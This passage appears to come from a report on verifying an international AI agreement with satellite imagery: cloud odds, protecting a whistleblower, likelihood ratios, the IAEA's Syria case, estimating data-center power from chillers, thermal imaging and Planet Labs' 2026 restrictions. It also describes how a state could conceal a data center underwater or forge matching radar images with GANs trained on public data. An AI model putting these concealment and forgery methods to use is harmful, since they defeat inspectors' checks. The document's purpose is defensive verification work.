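If each pass has a probability p of clear sky over the site and the passes are independent, the probability of at least one clear image in n passes is

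P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each pass has a 40 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 78 percent after three passes, about 92 percent after five (1 − 0.6⁵), and more than 99 percent after ten.

A site that is cloudy on one satellite pass is more likely to be cloudy on the next, because a weather system can cover it for days and some places are cloudy for a whole season. Fog that often fills a valley in mid-morning, when many optical satellites pass over, may hide a site there on successive passes even if the afternoons are clear.

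The effect can be large. Suppose half of all weeks are settled, with a 70 percent chance of clear sky per pass, and the other half are unsettled, with a 10 percent chance. The average is still 40 percent. But if all five passes fall in one week, the chance that every one fails is

½ × 0.3⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.30

so the chance of a clear image is only about 70 percent. Five passes in five separate weeks would bring it back to 92 percent if the weather in one week didn't affect the next. An inspectorate that can afford to wait should therefore spread its attempts over several weeks. One that can't wait can order a radar image instead.

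The inspectors should also ask for a separate cloud limit over a small area around the site. Otherwise the operator may count an order as complete if cloud covers less than 15 percent of a 100-square-kilometer image, even when that cloud hides the hall.

### Keeping the order from exposing the source

If inspectors order an image of a single building, the satellite operator's staff will know which building interests them, and a reseller or the operator's government may know too. The new image may also appear in the operator's public catalog, where the site's owner can look for it. If few people outside the owner's company know about the building, the owner may start looking for whoever reported it and begin to move equipment.

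The minimum area partly hides the inspectors' target. The hall takes up about one four-thousandth of a 100-square-kilometer image, although centering the area exactly on the hall would reveal it. The inspectors can hide it better by ordering images of unrelated sites at the same time. If they order images of 20 similar industrial buildings, including the hall, an observer who sees the list and knows nothing else has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing which one prompted the order. The other 19 sites have to be plausible targets, because the hall would be easy to pick out if they were wheat fields.

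Follow-up orders can undo this protection. If the second order also has 20 sites but only the hall appears on both lists, an observer who compares them can tell that the hall is the real target. The inspectors therefore have to order the same 20 sites each time. At the assumed price, three rounds of 20 images would cost $240,000, twenty times as much as watching the hall alone.

A permanent program would protect sources better. If an inspectorate routinely photographed several hundred large industrial buildings, the hall the employee reported might already be on its list, and it would not need to place a new order. Otherwise, it could add the hall at the next regular update, along with other changes to the list. That might delay the image by a month, which matters less for a building than for equipment that workers can remove overnight.

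A new image also protects the source after the inspectors make the allegation public, because they can show it to the accused state and keep the employee's file confidential. The file might identify the employee, for instance if it came from a monitor that only a few people use.

### Receiving and recording the image

The operator should send the full data product to the inspectors without passing it through the employee, a government or anyone else with an interest in the result.

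When the inspectors receive an image file, they can compute its hash, a short number derived from every bit of the file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The inspectors should compare their hash with the operator's, obtained through a separate channel. They should then store the original where nobody can overwrite it, work only on copies, and log who received the file, when, and under which order number.

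A matching hash shows that the file is the one the operator sent, but not that the image is genuine, which is the reason for using a second operator. The operator should also keep its own copy, so that the accused state can ask it directly instead of having to trust the inspectors.

### How much a new image changes the odds

Suppose the probability that the new image would show the hall, the rows of cooling units and the substation the employee described is 0.9 if the undeclared data center exists and 0.01 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90.

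If the inspectors initially thought the allegation was 10 percent likely, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 90 raises the odds to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 percent. The result depends heavily on the second number, as the table shows for the same starting estimate.

| Probability of a matching image if there is no such data center | Likelihood ratio of a match | Allegation's probability after a match | Allegation's probability after no match |
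|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 900 | 99% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 18 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The second number depends mainly on how a false source would choose the site. Someone who invents a hall and types in arbitrary coordinates will almost never be right, so 0.01 may be too high. But a liar who finds a real cold store on a map and describes its roof will nearly always be right. The bottom row then applies, and the image doesn't help the inspectors judge whether the source is truthful. In most rows, a failure to match is decisive if the view was clear and the coordinates were correct.

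The inspectors can lower the second number by testing details that the employee could not have copied from a public image. For example, the employee might say that workers added six cooling units at the north end of the roof in the last week of May. If the latest public image dates from February and the newly ordered one shows the six units, a lucky guess is unlikely, and the match shows that the employee has recent knowledge of the site. But someone who works at a cold store would know this too, so the inspectors still need evidence of what the building is for.

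They also cannot multiply the ratio by 90 again for a second image. If one operator's image shows the hall, another operator's image a week later will almost certainly show it too, whether the building is a data center or a cold store. The second image protects against a false or mistaken image from the first operator, but it adds almost no evidence about the building's purpose.

### How the IAEA uses satellite images

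The IAEA has more than two decades of experience with commercial satellite images. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with a resolution better than one meter, was launched in September 1999. According to Pabian's *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (2015), the agency set up its own image analysis unit two years later to have an independent capability.

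According to Quevenco, the IAEA's analysts use the images to check states' declarations, plan inspections, follow changes at known sites and look for undeclared activity. They also draw site plans for inspectors to take with them. Images matter most where inspectors can't go. For instance, the agency has no access to North Korea, so it follows the Yongbyon nuclear site in satellite images and keeps a plan ready in case inspectors return.

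The agency's rules allow it to consider images from states as well, and the Syrian case shows how it handled them.

### The Dair Alzour site in Syria

On 6 September 2007, Israel bombed a box-shaped building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA did not receive information alleging that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor until April 2008. Syria said it was a military site with no nuclear purpose. By then the agency could no longer order an image of the building, so it depended on images others had already taken.

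The IAEA described its evidence in a series of reports. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) covers the first months, including an inspection on 23 June 2008, and a 2011 report with the same title gives the agency's final assessment. Together they identify the following images of the site.

| When the satellite took the image | Supplier | What the IAEA found |
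|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2007 | Commercial | A building with the dimensions of a reactor of the alleged type |
| Shortly after the bombing | Two member states | Internal features that matched a reactor, including a cylindrical radiation shield and a spent fuel pond |
| Shortly after the bombing | Radar image that the IAEA procured itself | Consistent with the states' images, within the limits of its resolution |
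| In the weeks after the bombing | A member state | Syria recovering equipment and covering parts of the ruin |
| 24 October 2007 | Commercial | Large-scale clearing and levelling |

The agency could get no high-resolution commercial images from the 48 days after the bombing, when they would have been most useful. A photograph from a member state supported the claim that Syria had added walls and roof sections to hide the building's shape, so images from before the attack showed little of what was inside. The bombing exposed the interior, but Syria had cleared or buried the remains by 24 October, when the 48 days ended. Scoop's *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate* quotes the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, calling the absence of images "regrettable and indeed baffling".

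The most informative images therefore came from two states, which the agency did not name and which might have had an interest in the outcome. The agency used their images but also looked for its own evidence. The radar image was the closest it came to independent acquisition for those weeks, although the image almost certainly came from an archive, because the satellite had taken it months before the agency received the allegation. The radar image made it somewhat less likely that the two states had invented the scene, but an image that coarse could be consistent with many ruined buildings of the same shape.

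The agency also needed permission to show the states' images to Syria. AFP's *IAEA to confront Syria with imagery of suspect site soon* (2008) reported in late November 2008 that it had only recently obtained this. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009) records that by the following June the agency had offered to share all its satellite images, including those from states, and Syria had declined. Inspectors who license images themselves can avoid at least the wait for permission.

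Other evidence helped show what the building was for. Satellite images and the inspection revealed pipes and pumps that could supply enough river water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said the pumps served a water treatment plant 5 kilometers away, but they were not connected to it before the bombing. Inspectors also found particles of processed uranium in samples from the site. In 2011, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It explained that absolute proof is impossible in such cases, so it has to draw reasonable inferences from all the information it has.

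The agency reached no conclusion about three other locations that states had linked to the reactor, because Syria never let inspectors visit them. Satellite images indicated that shortly after the agency asked for access on 2 May 2008, the sites were landscaped and large containers were removed. The agency acknowledged that this might be unrelated to the reactor. Even so, inspectors with an insider's report should have a site photographed by satellite before they ask to visit it. Otherwise they may have nothing to compare with what they find.

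Events in 2026 supported the agency's assessment. After the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, Syria's new government let inspectors excavate at Dair Alzour. In August, the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, said the work "validates the long-standing evaluation", according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* that inspectors found the uncovered cooling system consistent with a reactor's. Inspectors also verified about 73 tonnes of uranium metal at another site, which they learned of from a letter the Syrian government sent in July. They had to tear down walls there to reach the metal.

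The reactor's purpose is still in dispute. Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* quotes Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, who sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons program and suggests that the plutonium may have been for North Korea. The finding that a reactor existed has held up for fifteen years, but one confirmed case can't show how often states supply accurate images.

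### What carries over to AI data centers

Inspectors looking for data centers could copy much of the IAEA's method. They could record who supplied each image, look for independent images to check the ones states supply, and get permission early to show the evidence to the accused. They could also compare a building's connections with its stated use, as the agency did with the pumps at Dair Alzour. If a state declared the employee's hall as a warehouse, it would need to explain why the building had a substation large enough for a small town.

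Inspectors would learn less from a data center's building than from a reactor's. The agency could compare the Syrian building with a known reactor of the same type at Yongbyon, because a reactor needs a thick radiation shield and certain other parts in a workable arrangement, but computers fit into almost any hall with power and cooling. Reactors also leave traces such as uranium particles, which inspectors found nine months after the bombing, while servers leave no comparable residue. Syria took up to seven weeks to strip and bury the ruin in view of foreign satellites, but a data center's owner could send servers out through a loading bay in ordinary lorries without visibly changing the roof.

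Inspectors of data centers, on the other hand, may be able to order images in time. The IAEA heard about Dair Alzour after the building was gone, but an employee could report a data hall that is still standing and in use. Inspectors could then order images at once and keep ordering them for months. If the owner moved the computers out, they would learn little from an image of the roof alone, but new images might show the trucks or the removal of cooling units.

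The IAEA had a legal agreement with Syria and a staff of inspectors, but at the time it got into only one of the four locations. An AI agreement could reduce some of these problems in advance. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could forbid interference with satellite monitoring and provide for data exchange, as US-Russian nuclear arms treaties have done. Baker and colleagues point out that it could also make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. Then a state that blocked a visit to the employee's hall would be in breach even if no image could show what was inside.

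## Comparing optical, radar and thermal observations

A new optical image can show the inspectors a hall with cooling units on its roof at the employee's coordinates, but not whether those units are running. If someone has corrupted the operator's files, the image may not show the real roof at all. Radar and thermal images measure other physical properties of the same site, so inspectors can use them to fill some of the gaps and to test the optical image.

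### What each sensor shows at a data center

Optical images are best for recognizing equipment. Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation. Chillers look like boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers have a few large fans. Backup generators are boxes without fans, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

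The size of a substation gives a rough idea of how much power a site can draw. At Colossus, the data center of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, the Federation's author saw a substation about as large as one that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts. She inferred the same capacity, and the utility had indeed announced another 150 megawatts for the site. But operators in China and the United Arab Emirates often put substations inside buildings, which hides the transformers.

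Radar images show shapes and metal in any weather. A row of chillers may appear as a line of evenly spaced bright spots, though a row of shipping containers could look similar. Radar also records the phase of each echo, which is the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. If a satellite passes twice along nearly the same path, an undisturbed roof returns almost the same pattern of phases both times, but ground that workers have dug up in between does not. Inspectors can therefore detect some construction work even when the two radar images look alike.

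Thermal images show how warm visible surfaces are. They don't directly show the heat a building gives off, much of which leaves a data center as warm air or water vapor. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) makes the same distinction for cities, where satellites measure the temperature of roofs and roads rather than of the air people feel. At the hypothetical hall, the sensor would mostly detect warm metal in and around the chillers.

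The table compares the main free source of each kind of image with the sharpest commercial images.

| Sensor | Main free source | Sharpest commercial images | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Sentinel-2, 10 m | About 0.3 m | Layout, fans, generators, transformers | Needs daylight and clear sky |
| Radar | Sentinel-1, about 5 × 20 m | About 0.25 m or finer | Building shape, metal, ground disturbance | Hard to tell one metal box from another |
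| Thermal | Landsat, 100 m | 3.5 m | Which equipment is warm | Needs clear sky; coarse |

Thermal sensors cannot measure ground temperature through cloud because water droplets and ice absorb the heat rising from the ground. Alfouly (2026) explains in *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* that the satellite instead records the temperature of the cloud top. Thin cloud is more misleading because the image still shows the ground but makes it look cooler than it is.

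### Measuring a building's height in two ways

An optical image and a radar image give separate measurements of a building's height. If an optical image shows a 24-meter shadow on level ground with the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, the shadow formula given earlier gives a height of 24 × tan 40°, or about 20 meters.

A radar satellite looks sideways and places each echo according to how long it took to return. Its incidence angle is the angle between the radar beam and a vertical line at the site. At 35 degrees, the top of a 20-meter wall is about 16 meters closer to the satellite than the foot of the wall (20 × cos 35°), so its echo returns first. The processing software assumes that the echo came from the ground and puts it at the spot on the ground that is equally far from the satellite. Each meter along the ground toward the satellite shortens the distance by only 0.57 meters (sin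 35°), so the top of the wall ends up much more than 16 meters out of place:

displacement = height × cos(incidence angle) ÷ sin(incidence angle) = 20 ÷ tan 35° ≈ 29 m

The wall appears as a bright strip reaching 29 meters from its base toward the satellite. On the far side of the building, where the beam can't reach the ground, the image is dark for 20 × tan 35°, or about 14 meters. The length of this shadow gives a third measurement of the height.

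With sharp commercial images, the measurements should agree to within about a meter. A two-pixel error in the shadow, at 0.3 meters per pixel, changes the calculated height by 0.5 meters, and a one-meter error in the radar displacement changes it by 0.7 meters. Sentinel-1 is too coarse for this test because a 10-meter error in the displacement would change the height by 7 meters.

A forger who supplies both images has to make them agree on every building and every large rooftop object. The displacement also has to point toward the satellite named in the file. A careful forger could do this by building a 3D model of the site and simulating both sensors, which takes more skill than typing a request into an image editor.

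Inspectors who obtain both images themselves only have to compare them. If the images give different heights for a building, the inspectors should check for sloping ground, a wrong date or an error in the stated viewing angle before suspecting fraud. If the heights agree, the inspectors have good evidence that a building of that size stands there, but no new evidence about what is inside.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

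Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so the size of a building's cooling equipment indicates how much computing it can support. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from what an overhead image shows, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Two formulas then convert cooling into electrical power:

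IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

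For example, if the roof of the hypothetical hall has 40 chillers and the model gives each a capacity of 1.5 megawatts, the total is 60 megawatts. Dividing by an assumed cooling overhead of 1.2 gives an IT power of 50 megawatts. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 shows that the whole site could draw 70 megawatts.

Epoch AI checked the model against a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute for each cooling-tower ton, and a ton equals 4,396 watts, so this flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, which differs from the model's result by less than 1 percent.

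Most estimates are less exact. Based on the specifications, a unit's true capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of it. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so errors at a new site could be larger. More cautiously, it expects 80 percent of IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the hypothetical hall, this means a range of about 36 to 70 megawatts. If the agreement required states to declare sites above 40 megawatts, the chiller count alone would not be enough to conclude confidently that the hall exceeded the limit.

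The largest reported error came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistically high figure for a building of that size. The method can also produce underestimates. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, so inspectors who saw no cooling units could wrongly conclude that it held few computers.

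Epoch AI usually combines the cooling model with other evidence. For Abilene, six sources put total power between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates 946 megawatts of IT power at the larger Colossus 2 site in Memphis, based on satellite and drone images, the cooling model and company disclosures. The method also works outside the United States, though often with fewer documents to check it against. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts of IT power at a site in Inner Mongolia, China.

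Even a rough estimate helps inspectors work out what the building is for. A cold store the size of the hypothetical hall would probably need only a few megawatts, so cooling equipment for 50 megawatts would be hard to explain. But some factories use that much power, and so do data centers that do no AI work. Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips from a site's power by assuming which chips the owner has bought. Inspectors investigating a secret site can't assume this, because the purchase of those chips is part of what the employee alleges.

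The estimate also measures capacity rather than use. Operators install spare chillers, and, as at Abilene, optical images don't reliably show when a finished building starts operating. A thermal image can help, since an idle chiller should be cooler than a working one.

### The thermal survey in Memphis

The best-documented case of heat exposing a false statement about a data center comes from xAI's Colossus. xAI could not get enough electricity from the grid at first, so it brought in gas turbines. On 9 April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines, according to its *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Gas Outlook reported that xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said a few days later that only 15 of the 35 were running.

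The photographs couldn't show whether he was right, because a turbine looks the same from above whether or not it is running. The center, which opposed the turbines, arranged a second flight with Southwings, a group of volunteer pilots, this time with a thermal camera. On 24 April, the center reported that more than 30 turbines were running. Gas Outlook reports that 33 of 35 were emitting heat.

The mayor's figure could have been true during the flight only if 18 idle turbines looked hot. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, but so many are unlikely to have just shut down. The survey can't show how many were running on the day he spoke, but it makes his account of the site very hard to believe.

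The images also affected what officials and the public could check later. xAI began removing turbines after complaints, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in an October satellite image. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later described a thermal drone survey of other xAI turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi.

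Inspectors couldn't easily use this method in another country, where they would need permission to fly over the site. Gas turbines are also easy to detect with a thermal camera because their exhaust is several hundred degrees Celsius, while a working chiller may be only 10 or 20 degrees warmer than its surroundings.

### Thermal images from satellites

Whether satellites can do the same job is less certain. The British company SatVu operates the sharpest commercial thermal satellites. In December 2025, it released an image, with a ground sample distance of 3.5 meters, of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The company said the image showed activity in the site's cooling systems and substations. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives the site's power consumption as 700 megawatts.

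The image is promising, but it is weak evidence that thermal imaging can find hidden sites. SatVu already knew where the data center was and what it did, and the site uses ten times as much power as the hypothetical hall. The image was also about two years old when SatVu published it. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* says it came from HotSat-1, before that satellite's camera failed, and HotSat-1 worked for only six months in 2023, according to The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026).

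Its successor, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) announced the start of commercial service in June. SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, told The National that the company's images can show a vehicle, while those from the public Landsat and Copernicus programs can show a building.

The difference matters at a data center because a coarse pixel mixes hot equipment with everything around it. Suppose the hypothetical hall has 40 chillers, each covering 30 square meters and 10 degrees warmer than the roof. Together they cover 1,200 square meters. Three Landsat thermal pixels cover 30,000 square meters, so the average temperature would rise by about

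10 °C × 1,200 ÷ 30,000 = 0.4 °C

Ordinary differences between roofs could hide this. But a HotSat-2 pixel covers about 12 square meters, so each chiller would cover an area of more than two pixels and might stand out clearly.

HotSat-2 also uses shorter wavelengths, where emission rises more steeply with temperature. At 4 micrometers, a surface emits about 50 percent more at 30 °C than at 20 °C. At 11 micrometers, near the wavelengths Landsat uses, the increase is only about 16 percent. Reflected sunlight interferes more at the shorter wavelength, so night images are usually better.

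Repeated thermal images can show which machines run at different times. SatVu's *Hot or Not* describes two images of the Golden Pass gas export plant in Texas, in which different turbines were active. An inspector could look for similar changes among a data center's chillers. But SynMax, which sells drone surveillance, argues that satellites can't confirm whether a data center is operating. Its *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports using thermal drones to confirm that the first two Abilene buildings were running. Each company benefits if its own view is accepted. No published study appears to have tested HotSat-2 on data centers whose operating status was known independently, including some that were idle.

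### The disputed "data heat island"

A much larger study claimed that data centers warm the land around them enough for public satellites to detect it. Fortune (2026) reported that a team led by the University of Cambridge had examined land surface temperatures around more than 6,000 data centers from 2004 to 2024. The team found an average rise of about 2 °C and a maximum of about 9 °C, with effects up to 10 kilometers away. The study had not yet been peer reviewed.

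If waste heat caused this, inspectors could use free images to search whole countries for secret data centers. The blogger Andy Masley argues that the effect isn't real. Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, notes that the study assumes waste heat is the cause. But construction also replaces fields with roofs, roads and parking lots, which get hotter in the sun even if no computers are running.

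Arithmetic supports the critics, at least for the more distant effects. A 100-megawatt data center that spread its heat evenly over a circle 10 kilometers in radius would add 0.3 watts per square meter, compared with roughly 200 from sunlight, averaged over day and night. Heat is more concentrated near the building, so the comparison doesn't rule out a local effect. To isolate that effect, researchers could compare new data centers with new warehouses of the same size and roof color. Until someone does, a warm patch in a Landsat image isn't evidence of heat from computers, because sunlight on a building can also produce one.

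### Data centers under water

An operator could also put the heat where a thermal sensor can't find it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculated whether a satellite could detect a seabed cluster drawing 150 to 200 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 H100 chips. They estimated the warming of the water as

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

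In the most easily detected case considered for the open coast, 200 megawatts of heat enters a current 100 meters wide that mixes to a depth of 10 meters. If the current is faster than 0.17 meters per second, as most coastal currents are, the water warms by less than 0.3 °C, which natural variation can hide. In a calm lake, a 150-megawatt cluster would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when only the upper water mixes.

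Teague and colleagues think HotSat-2's sharper images would not solve the problem. To measure the sea's temperature accurately, a satellite has to compare two longer wavelengths and correct for water vapor in the air, and HotSat-2 doesn't record those wavelengths. These are calculations rather than observations, but they suggest that inspectors would learn very little from a cool thermal image of the sea.

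Optical and radar satellites can't see a working data center 30 meters underwater either, but they could see it being built. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. Commercial ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, so an analyst can compare those broadcasts with radar images and pick out a ship that has switched its transmitter off. Repairs would bring ships back to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

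### Making a radar image from an optical one

If a source gives the inspectors an optical image and a radar image of the same hall, the two may not independently confirm each other, because software can turn one kind of image into the other. The survey by Abady and colleagues describes several such systems. Many are GANs trained on pairs of optical and radar images of the same places, so that the generator learns to produce a radar-like image to match an optical one.

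The free, public SEN12MS dataset can be used to train a model that translates optical images into radar images. It contains 180,662 sets of matching image patches, each with a Sentinel-1 radar image and a Sentinel-2 optical image of the same ground. A forger could add cooling units to an optical image and then translate the edited version into a radar image that also shows them. Because the radar image would be derived from the edited optical image, it would not be an independent observation of the site.

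A translated image may fail the height test because the software has no direct measurement of a building's height and must estimate it from shadows and similar scenes in its training data. Training at 10 meters per pixel also provides little information about the fine structure of a chiller. But the survey dates from 2022, and newer models may do better, so passing the test doesn't prove that an image is real.

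Asking for the full radar product is a stricter test. A picture contains only the brightness of the echoes, while the full product also contains their phases. Inspectors can compare those phases with an archived radar image taken from nearly the same orbit. Stable buildings should match closely, and a forger would need the archived data and a detailed simulation to fake that match. However, an inspectorate that can obtain the archived image can usually order a new one itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the image it was given.

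### Why several sensors can still be wrong together

The argument that a forger can't fool several sensors at once holds only if the sensors could go wrong for different reasons. The likelihood ratios from two images can be multiplied only when an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely.

Suppose the claim is only that a hall with rows of cooling units stands at the coordinates. If an optical image and a radar image each have the likelihood ratio of 90 from the earlier example (0.9 ÷ 0.01), multiplying them gives 8,100.

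Suppose one company runs both satellites, and an intruder in its computers could replace both images. The table shows how the combined ratio changes when part of each image's 0.01 chance of a false match comes from such an intrusion.

| Chance that a shared fault makes both images match falsely | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,100 |
| 0.0005 | About 1,370 |
| 0.005 | About 160 |
| 0.01 | 81 |

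In the third row, for example, the chance that both images match a false claim is 0.005 from the shared fault plus only about 0.000025 from two separate errors. The ratio is therefore 0.81 ÷ 0.005025, or about 160. In the last row, every error is shared and the second image adds nothing. (The ratio drops slightly below 90 because a real hall now has to match in two images.)

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has published real ones. But the example shows that a small shared risk matters more than the accuracy of either sensor. Buying a radar image from a second company in another country may therefore help the inspectors more than buying a sharper one from the first company.

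Using separate operators doesn't remove every common point of failure. If the employee gave the wrong coordinates, all the satellites would observe the wrong place. A single reseller that delivers all the files, or a single analyst who examines them all, is also a common point of failure.

A real building that resembles the alleged one is the hardest shared source of error to remove. If the hall is a bank's data center, the optical, radar and thermal observations will all match the employee's description even though the allegation about AI is false.

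### When genuine images seem to disagree

Comparing sensors can also make a true allegation look false. Suppose an optical satellite and a radar satellite both image the 20-meter building from the east. In an optical image taken 25 degrees from vertical, the roof appears about 9 meters too far west. In the radar image, it appears 29 meters too far east. An analyst who laid one image over the other would find the roofs 38 meters apart and might think they belonged to different buildings. The place to compare is the foot of the wall, which should line up in both images.

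Resolution causes similar mistakes. If the employee reports 40 separate chillers, a 3.5-meter thermal image may show a few long warm bands, because units 2.5 meters wide with narrow gaps between them blur together. Landsat's thermal images can also mislead because they look sharper than they are. The US Geological Survey distributes them with 30-meter pixels, but the sensor measures patches 100 meters wide.

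Image dates matter most when comparing equipment and heat. Workers can install a row of chillers between a radar image in February and an optical image in March. A data center may shut down for a day of maintenance, or run few of its chillers on a cold night because outside air does much of the cooling. Before ordering the images, the inspectors should therefore write down what each sensor ought to show on the planned date and what would count as a contradiction.

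A cool roof is the result most likely to mislead the inspectors. If the optical image shows 40 chillers and the thermal image shows no warm ones, the hall may be idle, unfinished, or running with its heat masked by thin cloud. The inspectors can order another thermal image on a clear, warm night and compare the chillers with the roof of an ordinary warehouse nearby. If the chillers are no warmer than that roof on several such nights, the employee's claim that the hall was running becomes doubtful, though the inspectors still need to explain the hall.

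## Withheld images, physical decoys and other limits

Inspectors can compare images of the employee's hall only if someone will supply the images. In 2026, the American operator Planet Labs stopped selling images of Iran and its neighbors at the US government's request. Inspectors who get a new image can still misread it, because a state can build decoys, cover equipment or move it between satellite passes.

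### Planet's restrictions

Early in the Iran war, journalists used satellite images, many of them from Planet, to investigate a strike that killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The images helped show that the missile was probably American. A week into the war, Planet began withholding images. The first three rows of the table draw on CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in an American journalism magazine, and the last two draw on the later reports discussed below.

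| Date in 2026 | Area | What Planet did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones | Delayed new images by 96 hours |
| 9 to 11 March | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | Delayed new images by 14 days |
| 4 April | Iran and the wider conflict region | Withheld images indefinitely, back to 9 March |
| About 1 to 3 July | Nearly 800 sites in Iran | Restored access |
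| November | Parts of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon | Still restricted access |

The second row gives a range because CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) dates Planet's notice to 9 March and CJR dates it to 11 March.

In March, a Planet spokesperson said the 14-day delay was "Planet's decision" and that no government had required it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, the company said it was withholding images indefinitely to comply with a US request. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended, and that it would meanwhile release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

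In July Planet released about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to Israel National News. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the BBC, reported that most of the Middle East remained restricted, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. SatNews's description of the release as the end of restrictions across the region was therefore too broad.

Reports from the autumn support the BBC's account. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarized a New York Times report that listed wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon as restricted. At the end of November, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (Euronews, 2026) named Gaza and southern Lebanon. Neither article establishes whether imagery of Israel and Iraq was still withheld by then. Abdel-Ghani's article includes a Planet image of a Saudi airport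 from 18 September, so the restrictions had exceptions.

### Whether other operators received the request

Planet said in its April email that the US government had asked "all satellite imagery providers" to withhold images voluntarily. Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, told Reuters that the government had not contacted the company. Planet has first-hand knowledge only of the request it received, so its email is good evidence of that request but much weaker evidence about other companies. When CJR asked several of them, BlackSky declined to comment, and Iceye, Satellogic and Capella Space did not reply.

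Vantor may not have needed a request, because it already restricted images of the same kinds of areas. Its controls can limit who orders new images or buys old ones of areas where US and allied forces are operating or adversaries are attacking. The company said it had kept the same policies for years and decided for itself when to apply them. It told Gohd (2026), in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that its current controls were not a response to a specific US request. In December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) cited the New York Times as saying that companies had responded to government requests, but it did not name Vantor among them.

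The two companies' policies would affect inspectors differently. Planet's satellites kept taking pictures while software hid them from customers, SatNews reported, so Planet could release the missing months in July. A limit on who may order new images can leave permanent gaps, because a picture that nobody orders may never be taken. Inspectors' contracts could require the operator to keep photographing the listed sites during any restriction and to store the images until it can deliver them. A four-month wait would matter little for a hall that stands for years, but it would matter more if the owner were removing servers.

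According to Alta Grove (2026), Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said in June that "all our core customers continue to have access in that area, straight away". An inspectorate would want to be designated a core customer in its contract.

### Security reasons and objections

Both companies said they wanted to keep adversaries from using their images against allied forces and civilians. Planet had previously delayed its images of Gaza by 30 days during the war there, Space War reported.

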